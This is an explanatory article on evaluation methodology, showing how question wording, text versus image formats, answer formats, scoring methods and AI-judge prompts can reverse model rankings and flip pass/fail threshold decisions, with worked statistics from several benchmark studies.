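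All nine models got the same 43 theorems right in the original wording. On those, DeepSeek V3's rate was 4.7% (2 theorems) and Haiku's was 41.9% (18 theorems). In the full set of 103 theorems, 84 met that condition, and the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. Asking each question eight times showed that nearly all of Haiku's changed answers were repeatable and not due to chance. The differences among most of the other models were too small to rank them.

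### A reversal that rests on a few questions

On comparison order, GPT-4o failed 0.0% of the rewordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7%. On definitions, GPT-4o did worse, failing 10.0% compared with Sonnet's 6.0%.

Thomas and Thomas advise caution because the two kinds of rewording with the fewest items, 24 and 26, produce the most extreme reversals. They treat the effect as a sign that rankings can change, not as a precise ordering. I would be even more cautious, because these figures come from the 50-theorem set, where the gap on definitions is at most five failures against three. In the full set, Sonnet's failure rate on comparison order was 8.3%, or 2 questions out of 24.

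One of Sonnet's failures is also debatable. The question was whether 0 ≤ √x for any real number *x*. The expected answer is "true", because the theorem library defines the square root of a negative number as 0. In ordinary mathematics, the square root of a negative number isn't a real number, and nobody told the models which convention to use. The reworded question meant the same thing as the original, but the expected answer was questionable for both.

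### Checks to run before comparing models

1. **Do the versions carry the same information?** Convert one back into the other. Someone who hasn't seen the FEN string can type out the position from the picture, and a computer can compare the two strings.
2. **Do they have the same answer?** Have an expert solve each version without seeing the answer key, or use software where it can work out the answer. Then run the cross-model check and read what it flags.
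3. **Do people find them about equally hard?** Give each version to similar groups of people who know the subject, since versions with the same content can still differ in difficulty. If people also lose 20 points on pictures, a model that loses 20 has no special weakness there.
4. **Are the images legible?** Look at them as the model receives them, after the harness has resized them. van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that the text was readable at their lowest resolution. If the image contains text, have the model transcribe it too, and report the scores with and without the questions it misread.

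Photographs of failed experiments need a different version of the first check, because nobody can convert a description back into the photograph. One expert could describe the photograph without knowing what went wrong. One group of experts would then diagnose the failure from the description alone, and another group from the photograph alone. If the two groups often disagree, the description has probably left out useful information or hinted at the answer.

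When a question fails a check, the tester should remove it from every format, ideally before seeing any model's score. Removing questions that early isn't possible with the cross-model check, because it relies on the models' answers. A tester who uses it should publish the ranking both with and without the deleted questions.

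## Test whether the ranking changes between text and images

A tester who has matched text and image versions of a test can give both to the same models and compare the rankings. SEAM's scores are good for learning to do this because its versions match and it has 3,200 questions. Tang and colleagues published the scores in August 2025, so the models are now more than a year old.

### Measure how far two rankings agree

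Here are the five models that scored highest on text, with scores in percent. The text scores are for SEAM's symbolic versions.

| Model | Text | Images | Both together | Same answer on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 83.0 | 63.0 |
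| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 67.9 | 59.4 |

The two best models on text were the two worst of the five on images. When questions included both the notation and the picture, GPT-5 ranked first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than it had on the notation alone.

Kendall's tau turns the disagreement between two rankings into one number, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the opposite order. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether the same one leads in both formats:

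tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

1. Five models make 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs.
2. Three pairs keep their order. Opus 4.1 leads Sonnet 4 in both formats, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both lead Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The other seven pairs swap.
4. Tau is (3 − 7) ÷ 10 = -0.4.

The apparent strong disagreement depends heavily on which models are in the table. The ten proprietary models that Tang and colleagues tested make 45 pairs, of which 35 keep their order and 10 swap, so tau is (35 − 10) ÷ 45, or about 0.56. For all 21 models, including the open ones, 193 pairs keep their order and 17 swap, so tau is 0.84.

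Including weak models raises tau because they score below strong ones in any format. Comparing only the top five removes these weak-strong pairs and leaves models with similar scores, which are more likely to change order between formats.

Choosing the five models by their text scores exaggerates the disagreement further. A model can get into the top five partly because the text format suits it, and that advantage disappears on images. Choosing the top five by image score would replace Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and give a tau of +0.2. A tester should therefore choose the models before seeing any scores, and report which ones were used to calculate tau.

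A tau for a large group of models also doesn't help much when a release decision compares a new model with one particular older model. The tester then needs to know whether those two swap ranks between text and images, and whether the swap could be due to chance.

### Check whether a reversal could be luck

A score on *n* questions has a standard error, which is roughly how far it would typically move if the tester drew a new set of similar questions. For the gap between two models with scores *p* and *q*, written as fractions, the standard error is approximately

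√( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

A common rule is to trust a lead that is at least about twice its standard error. A rank reversal consists of two leads in opposite directions, so both have to meet this rule.

| Lead | Format | Size (points) | Standard error | Size ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 over GPT-5 | Text | 2.3 | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 over Opus 4.1 | Images | 5.4 | 1.22 | 4.4 |
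| Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 | Text | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 over Sonnet 4 | Images | 8.7 | 1.23 | 7.1 |

Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 pass in both formats, so their reversal is probably real. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 also count as a swapped pair in tau, but they are tied on text, so the evidence shows only that GPT-5 is better on images.

Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 show a model-by-format interaction, which is the part of the score differences that arises because formats help some models more than others. Sonnet 4 scores 26.3 points lower on images than on text, and GPT-5 scores 17.2 points lower. An interaction can be large without reversing the ranking. It matters for thresholds either way, because no single correction will turn text scores into image scores.

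Of the seven pairs among the top five models that swap order between text and images, four pass the test in both formats. But testing ten pairs makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. A standard correction for this raises the threshold from about 2 to about 2.8 standard errors. Only two reversals then pass, the one between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5-mini and the one between Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 on text is below the higher threshold.

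This may be too strict, because the formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Models that answer the same questions tend to succeed and fail together, which makes the gap between them more precise. A tester with the individual answers can use

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ÷ n

where *b* is the number of questions only the first model got right and *c* the number only the second got right. If just one of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 was right on 20% of the text questions (an invented figure), the standard error would fall from 0.97 to 0.79 points and the lead would pass the stricter bar too.

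### Split the result by subject

A standard error accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the choice of subjects, which matters more here.

| Subject | Text: Opus 4.1 | Text: GPT-5 | Images: Opus 4.1 | Images: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80.6 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Chemistry | 94.5 | 91.0 | 85.1 | 75.8 |
| Music | 58.1 | 80.6 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Graphs | 97.4 | 79.1 | 39.4 | 68.4 |

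Opus 4.1 answers almost every graph question correctly when the graph is given as a grid of numbers, but fewer than half when it is given as a drawing. Removing the graph questions swaps the leader in both formats. GPT-5 then leads on text by 80.9 to 77.7, and Opus 4.1 leads on images by 63.9 to 61.6, though its lead is small enough to be due to chance.

SEAM therefore does not show that Opus 4.1 is generally better for text and GPT-5 for pictures. In chemistry, for example, the ranking does not reverse. A tester should use the subject named in the threshold claim and treat an average over other subjects as background.

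### Compare answers as well as scores

A model can get the same score in two formats and still get different questions right. So Tang and colleagues also recorded how often a model gave the same final answer to both versions of a question. GPT-5 did so 62.7% of the time.

That figure needs a baseline, because two accurate sets of answers will often match by chance. If GPT-5's success on one version told us nothing about its success on the other, the expected agreement would be

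0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) ÷ 3 ≈ 53%

The first part is the chance that both answers are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same one of the three wrong options. (Tang and colleagues use a slightly simpler baseline that assumes equal accuracy in both formats.) The highest agreement possible with GPT-5's two scores is about 83%. Its actual agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to the maximum, and so is Opus 4.1's.

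GPT-5's failures on images therefore include questions it doesn't otherwise find hard, so a wrong answer to a question shown as an image is weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem. If a tester gives a model credit for every question it gets right in at least one format, a model that guessed blindly among four options in both formats would get credit for 44% of the questions. The tester therefore has to compare the score with a baseline of 44% instead of the usual 25%.

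### Psychological tests with human baselines

SEAM has no human scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) includes some for NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three psychological tests for AI models. The first results, on ten models, came out in March 2026.

- **Matrix puzzles.** The model works out the missing cell in a three-by-three grid. In the picture version the cells contain shapes. In the text version they contain strings of characters that follow rules such as "one more vowel in each column".
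- **Spatial memory.** The model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens. It loses marks for reopening a box it should know is empty.
- **Card sorting.** The model matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. The rule changes once the model has got it right five times in a row.

The matrix puzzles put three of the models in three different orders.

| | Text, eight options (%) | Text, free answer (%) | Images, eight options (%) |
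|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| People | 43.0 | 44.4 | 81.4 |

A separate breakdown by puzzle type implies image scores of about 10% for Grok and 22% for Sonnet. That gives each model two more correct answers and doesn't change the order.

Across all ten models, tau between the rankings on eight-option text and on images is -0.04, so a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Qwen3-VL-235B ranked seventh on text and first on images.

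One reason to be careful with this result is that GPT-5 used step-by-step reasoning on these puzzles, while Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Haznitrama and colleagues switched it off for those two models because their reasoning used up their output limits. Reasoning may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage on text with eight options, since the four other models tested both with and without reasoning all scored higher there without it.

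Grok and Sonnet are a fairer pair, because neither used reasoning. Grok leads by 13 points on text with options and by 17 with free answers, and Sonnet leads by 12 on images. With 200 text puzzles and 140 picture puzzles, all three leads are more than 2.5 times their standard errors. Grok's image score is below the 12.5% expected from blind guessing, so it apparently can't do the picture puzzles at all, and Sonnet can do them only a little.

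But the text and image puzzles are not matched, since counting vowels in a string and tracking shapes in a grid are different problems. People scored 43% on text and 81% on images, while all three models did worse on images. The human comparison is rough, because the image score comes from an earlier study and only nine people took the text puzzles, with 15 questions in each answer format. Still, the change in ranking may be due to the puzzles as much as to the presentation.

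The spatial memory test is better matched. The table shows the hard version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of valid guesses without avoidable errors, so a perfect score is 1.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.631 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.793 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.622 |
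| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| People | 0.970 | 0.957 |

Eleven people took this test. The table shows their scores from sessions in which they could see all their earlier moves, as the models could. They did about equally well in both formats, so the models' lower scores on the picture version aren't explained by it being harder for everyone. The answer format also changes, from a box number in the text version to a grid coordinate in the picture version. People handled this change, but many of the models' errors were coordinates where there was no box.

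Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost tied near the top of the scale on text, but on images one fails completely and the other does fairly well. A tester who used only text would have no reason to suspect this difference. This is a common problem with easy tests. On the version with eight boxes, nine of the ten models got a perfect score on text, so those scores can't be used to rank the nine.

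Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.630 on the easy picture version, but the standard deviation over its three runs was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three runs are too few to rank it above or below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.408 and varied almost as much.

Card sorting gives a cleaner comparison of Grok and Sonnet because both models used their normal reasoning. On the easy version, Grok scored 0.836 on text and 0.336 on images, while Sonnet scored 0.764 on text and 0.800 on images. People who could see their earlier moves scored about 0.86 in both formats. Grok's small lead on text could be due to chance, and on the hard version Sonnet was slightly ahead. The card test therefore supports the view that Grok 4 Fast was unusually weak on images, but it doesn't show a clear reversal in ranking.

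### Do not rank models near the floor

Gaps and rankings are misleading when scores are close to zero. *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked models to imagine folding a sheet of paper, punching a hole in it and unfolding it. The model had to list every hole in the unfolded sheet, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The test had 315 problems in text and as images, and 900 as videos.

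| | Text (%) | Images (%) | Video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.1 lost a slightly larger share of its correct answers than Opus 4.1 did when the format changed from text to images. It went from 10 correct answers to 1, while Opus 4.1 went from 55 to 8. GPT-5.1's score fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 for Opus 4.1, but it had scored only about 3 points on text, so the smaller drop doesn't show that it is less sensitive to format.

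The five models rank in the same order on text and images, except for a tie at the bottom. This is only weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o each solved one image problem and Claude 4 solved three. Claude 4 ranks below Opus 4.1 on text and above it on video, but this reversal rests on only 14 correct answers against 11 out of 900.

Partial credit is of limited help. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that solved no image problems, scored 18.6% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 18.7%.

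The text version also left out the direction in which each hole points, so models had less to get right. This explains some of the gap between text and images.

A small gap can be as misleading as a large one. *TwinICL* (2026), which tests how well models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, includes six tasks where the gap was small but the models scored near chance in both formats. Before interpreting any gap, a tester should check that at least one of the two scores is well above chance and that neither is close to 100%.

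### Results on newer models

Some tests from the second half of 2026 still show reversals, and the clearest one involves two small models.

*Maths and science questions as images of text.* Lau and colleagues ran three recent models on two sets of questions.

| | Maths: text (%) | Maths: images (%) | Science: text (%) | Science: images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
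| Gemma4-31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

Within each subject, the models rank in the same order on text and images. The order does change between subjects, with Gemini last in maths and first in science, though the maths scores are too close together to mean much. Format still matters for a threshold here, because a 70% cut-off in science would separate Gemma from Gemini only on images. Gemini's science lead over Gemma doubles from 5.9 points on text to 11.8 on images.

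*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports a comparison similar to SEAM's. In one task, models use a formula or a plotted curve to decide whether a function is even or odd. In another, they use a grid of numbers or a drawing to work out how much can flow through a network. Models scored higher with text than with images in 19 of 20 comparisons, typically by 14 points on functions and 32 on networks.

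Networks are the exception, and the ranking there reverses sharply. The small Google model Gemma 4 E2B fell from 71.9% on text to 21.9% on images, while Qwen3.5 9B rose from 26.6% to 55.5%. Qwen's image score was still far higher than its text score after the researchers excluded unreadable answers, so those answers don't explain its result.

Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, show no such pattern on the function task. Both scored 98.4% on formulas. On curves, Sonnet scored 85.5% and Terra 84.3%, but Terra was slightly ahead with a second set of instructions. They appear to be tied in both formats.

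The best evidence on the newest models comes from *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on competition-level chemistry problems. Every problem has at least one figure, and every figure has a written description of what a competent reader would get from it. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures than with the descriptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 scored slightly higher with the figures.

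That is a clear model-by-format interaction among leading models. A model from the first group that leads one from the second by less than 6.5 points on descriptions will fall behind it on figures. Part of the drop on figures may come from losing the help that the written descriptions give, rather than from weakness at chemistry.

*Questions about documents.* A model can also score higher on images than on text. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.8% of questions about a company's documents correctly from images of the pages and 63.3% from their text. Plain text can lose tables, figures and layout, so the two versions may not have contained the same information. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's text score is an upper limit on its image score.

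### Symbols, ordinary language and pictures together

Most of these studies compare two formats. A full comparison would test the same models on the same problems presented as symbols, ordinary language and pictures. Few such tests exist for current models.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GEB-Bench*, come closest. They express abstract patterns, such as recursion, as a picture of a scene, as a story and as a mathematical statement, and ask models to name the pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-5.5 in all three formats. GPT-5.2 and Gemma-4-31B swapped places:

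| | Picture (%) | Story (%) | Mathematical statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.9 | 81.0 | 88.0 |

None of these leads is convincing. The scores for mathematical statements all come in steps of 4 points, which suggests there were only 25 questions, so an 8-point lead would be two questions. The versions also share a pattern but not their content, so a story and a picture may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to format.

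Chess would allow a three-way test, since software can produce each position as a string, a description and a picture. *Beyond Accuracy* tests the string and the description, with one call for each. The paper acknowledges that single calls can't separate the effect of format from the variation a model shows when it gets the same input twice. A tester who adds the picture should therefore run every version several times and count a difference between formats only if it is clearly larger than the difference between repeats.

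## Choose how the model answers and how the answer is scored

Matched versions control what the model receives, but a tester also has to decide what the model should send back and what counts as correct. Either decision can change a ranking or a threshold result, even if every question stays the same.

### One question scored three ways

Here are three ways to test a model on the rook endgame, in which Re8 is checkmate. The responses are invented.

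| Method | What the model receives | What the tester scores | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The position, the question and four moves: (A) Re7, (B) Re8, (C) Rd1, (D) g3 | The letter the model writes | "B", which is correct |
| Free answer | The position and the question | The move the model writes | "Rook to e8, mate", which a person would accept but software looking for "e1e8" would not |
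| Option probabilities | The position, the question and the four moves | The option to which the model gives the highest probability | Re7 22%, Re8 30%, Rd1 27%, g3 21%, which counts as correct |

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the right answer or by eliminating the wrong ones. A checkmate has to attack the king, and Re8 is the only listed move that does, so a model could choose it without checking whether the king can escape. With a free answer, the model has to find the move itself and write it in a form the scorer accepts.

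Multiple choice also rewards guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

so a score of 70% implies that it knows 60% of the answers. But if the model can always rule out two wrong options, the last term becomes (1 − k)/2, and the same 70% implies that it knows only 40%. A standard correction for blind guessing would miss this. Earlier studies, which Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reviews, found that models often pick the least wrong option and that the options in many popular benchmarks give away the answer.

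In the third method, the tester reads the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) instead of letting the model write an answer. Every question gets a usable answer, so notation can't cause a failure. But the method gives full credit for even a very slight preference for the right answer, as in the table, and usually doesn't let the model reason before answering.

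The tester also has to choose whether to compare the probabilities of the option letters or of the options' full text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage. An option with three tokens at 60% each gets 0.6³, or about 22%, and loses to a single-token option at 25%. Only some testers correct for length.

### Free answers lower some scores and raise others

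Gringras gave five leading models of early 2026 the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and free-answer form.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Multiple choice (%) | Free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knows exam material | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| AI factual recall | Knows facts about AI systems | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| BBQ | Avoids social stereotypes | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
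| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | 33.7 | 53.3 |

Free answers lowered the knowledge score by 9.2 points, which is expected if the options had been helping, but raised the bias score by 4.8 points (before rounding). Many BBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the passage doesn't say, and the right response is that nobody can tell. That response may be easier to give in a free answer.

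But the scoring method changed along with the answer format. Software scored the multiple-choice letters, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the free answers. As Gringras acknowledges, the gaps reflect the whole procedure, not just the answer format. The judge doesn't seem to have been lenient everywhere, since scores on AI factual recall barely changed, but it had different instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on some of them.

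The bias result was originally much larger. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the same study, reported a rise of 16.2 points, from 83.0% on multiple choice to 99.2% on free answers. The October revision of the paper raised the multiple-choice score to 94.3% and left the free-answer score unchanged, which reduced the apparent format effect by more than two-thirds.

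The top-scoring model on sycophancy also changed with the answer format, as it did in NeuroCognition's matrix puzzles. GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 with free answers. Switching from multiple choice to free answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus's by 32.9. Each lead was about 15 points, a little under twice its standard error with 70 questions, so the reversal is plausible but uncertain. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect.

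A harness can change the answer format partway through a test. In one of Gringras's setups, the model split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls and combined the results. Those calls rarely included the answer options, although the final step did. TruthfulQA scores fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and the missing options plausibly explain part of the drop. A tester who uses such a harness should check the text sent in each call.

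### How often settings reverse a ranking

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked how easily someone could reverse a comparison between two models by choosing different but reasonable settings. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes), ToxiGen (recognising implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests).

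They varied four settings:

- **Instructions:** four wordings, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Randomness:** none, moderate or high when the model chooses its words.
- **Worked examples:** zero, three or five in the prompt.
- **Scoring:** free answers, which software reads, or option probabilities.

Free answers allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of settings. Option probabilities don't involve randomness, so they allow only 4 × 3 = 12. Four benchmarks work with both, so each has 36 + 12 = 48 combinations. CrowS-Pairs works only with option probabilities, so it has 12. Across three models, there are 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

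The study's rank-flip rate is the share of settings that go against the more common verdict on two models:

rank-flip rate = the smaller of (settings where A leads, settings where B leads) ÷ all settings

For the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, one model led in 23 of the 48 settings and the other led in at least as many, so the rate is 23 ÷ 48, or 47.9%. The rate can range from zero, when the lead never reverses, to 50%. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark.

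| Benchmark | All settings (%) | Free answers only (%) | Probabilities only (%) | Orderings of the three models, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2 | 36.1 | 16.7 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0 | – | 25.0 | 3 |

On every benchmark, changing only the settings could reverse the ranking of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, a tester could produce all six orderings of the three models. Some of these results depend on less standard settings, though. One of the XSTest orderings appears only with high randomness, and the CrowS-Pairs reversals disappear without the step-by-step instructions.

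The effect of the scoring method differs between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, all 12 settings that used option probabilities ranked the models in the same order, so every reversal involves free answers. Switching only the scoring method changed Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. On ToxiGen, verdicts were unstable with either method.

The rank-flip rate counts a change from half a point ahead to half a point behind the same as a change from 20 points ahead to 20 behind. The three models' scores were also fairly close. On ToxiGen, for example, Qwen averaged 81.1% across all settings, Mistral 79.8% and Yi 75.7%. The rate therefore shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are large. A tester could make the rate more informative by counting only leads that are at least twice their standard error.

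### How often settings disagree about a threshold

Li and colleagues also propose a compliance flip rate, which is more useful for threshold decisions. It is the share of pairs of settings where a model passes a cut-off under one and fails it under the other.

Suppose a model passes in 36 of 48 settings and fails in 12:

1. There are 48 × 47 ÷ 2 = 1,128 possible pairs of settings.
2. Each of the 36 passes can pair with each of the 12 failures, which gives 432 pairs that disagree.
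3. The rate is 432 ÷ 1,128, or 38%.

The general formula, for *n* settings and a share *p* that pass, is

compliance flip rate = 2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

On TruthfulQA with a 50% cut-off, 38.3% of pairs of settings disagreed about whether Qwen passed. For Mistral, the figure was 51.1%, the highest possible with 48 settings, because it passed in exactly half of them. With a 70% cut-off, both figures fell to zero because neither model reached 70% in any setting. On ToxiGen, every model scored at least 50% in every setting. The choice of settings therefore matters more to a threshold decision when a model's scores are close to the cut-off.

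The rate doesn't show whether a model mostly passes or mostly fails. A model that passes in 12 of 48 settings gets the same 38% as one that passes in 36, so a report should also give the number of passes.

Changing the evaluation package (the software that runs the benchmark) can matter as much as changing the settings. Li and colleagues ran a higher-precision version of Qwen through three widely used packages, with no randomness and no worked examples. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measured slightly different things, since one compared the probabilities of the full answers, another compared those of the letters, and each drew its own 300 questions. Knowing which benchmark was used is therefore not enough to reproduce a score.

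SafetyRepro covers only three small models, which the researchers compressed to fit on a consumer graphics card, and one sample of about 295 questions per benchmark. When they repeated a small part of the test with less compression, the ordering matched in 17 of 18 comparisons. They chose the settings by hand, so a rank-flip rate of 48% doesn't mean that laboratories would disagree 48% of the time. The study is good evidence that such reversals can happen, but only weak evidence of how often they happen among leading models.

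### Is the sensitivity just bad scoring?

A model may answer correctly however the instructions are worded, yet lose marks because the scoring software fails to recognise the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 wordings of the instructions, and compared conventional scoring with an AI judge that checked each answer against the correct one.

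The table shows how well the model rankings agreed between wordings, measured by Spearman's correlation, which uses the same scale as Kendall's tau. Each row uses the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
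| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the wording. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that the scoring method failed on some wordings, not that the model lacked the science knowledge.

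The MATH result shows that scoring rules can also work well. That benchmark's software simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms.

This argument has two limits. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method used option probabilities while the judge scored written answers, so the comparison changed both how the models answered and how the answers were scored. In SafetyRepro's results, option probabilities also gave a single ordering on TruthfulQA, so they aren't always the less stable method.

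More importantly, some of the answers themselves changed with the wording. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 wordings. The answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% for ARC-Challenge. Because people did the marking, rigid scoring software can't be the cause. Gains and losses can cancel out and leave the average steady, so a tester who wants to know whether a model can solve a particular dangerous problem can't rely on the average.

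Scoring errors are still common enough to check for first. In Gringras's study, one program looked for a capital letter as the answer and mistook the "I" in "I can determine that..." for an option. Fixing the error cut the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15. The original gap had looked plausible, and Gringras found the error only by reading the raw answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore got different results from the same model on the same maths benchmark, and traced the difference to how they read the answers and how long they allowed answers to be.

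### Labels and punctuation can affect the model itself

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found a kind of sensitivity that better scoring would not remove. "VQA" stands for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. They tested seven models on five datasets and changed only how the options looked:

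4 kinds of label (such as A or 1) × 4 kinds of punctuation × 3 ways to separate the options = 48 formats

They also rotated the order of the options, so a preference for a particular position can't explain the results. Rankings still reversed often. In the most extreme example, the model LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first, and its accuracy changed by almost 50 points, when the labels changed from lowercase letters in brackets to capitals followed by dots.

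Part of the cause is how models break text into tokens. A model may read "(A)" as the tokens "(A" and ")", so the separate token "A", which it has to give as its answer, never appears in the question. Several models did worse in formats where this happened. It never happened to Gemma-3, whose accuracy varied the least.

Clear differences between models mostly held across formats. On one dataset, GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in all 48 formats, and the larger of two Gemma-3 models also beat the smaller in all 48. The larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models lost to the smaller in 7 of them. GPT-5.2-mini's own score ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, so whether it passed a 70% cut-off would have depended on punctuation, although it always beat nano. Rosenthal and colleagues also found that multiple-choice rankings were only weakly related to free-answer rankings, so averaging over the 48 formats would not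 replace a free-answer test.

A model's scores may be stable across prompt layouts on an easy test but not on a harder one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five recent models facts about a fictional world as plain text, prose, a table or text with headings and bullet points. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly in every layout until the text reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. No layout was best throughout, and at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between layouts.

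### AI judges give stable rankings but unstable scores

An AI judge can recognise a correct answer in many forms, but the wording of its instructions is another setting to choose. The wording matters less when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges. Deciding whether a response is harmful leaves more room for interpretation.

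*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Across pairs of prompts, the model rankings had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one pair of models on average.

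Most of the reversals were in the middle of the table. Under all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harmful responses, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for lowest. MiniMax's lead was small, though. When Zhang resampled the requests, MiniMax and GPT-4.1 switched order between at least two prompts in about half of the resamples. In a second experiment that also varied the judge model, mean tau fell to 0.74.

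This is good evidence that rankings can survive changes in scoring, but it is much less reassuring about thresholds. DeepSeek ranked last under every judge prompt, yet its harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the prompt. If a policy allowed a maximum of 20%, DeepSeek would pass under three prompts and fail under nine, a compliance flip rate of 41%.

The size of the swing depends on the kind of harm. The measured harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. A tester concerned with biological weapons therefore can't assume that the 24-point swing in DeepSeek's overall rate applies to that risk. Still, 4.3 points is large next to the 5.5% average harmful-response rate for chemical and biological requests.

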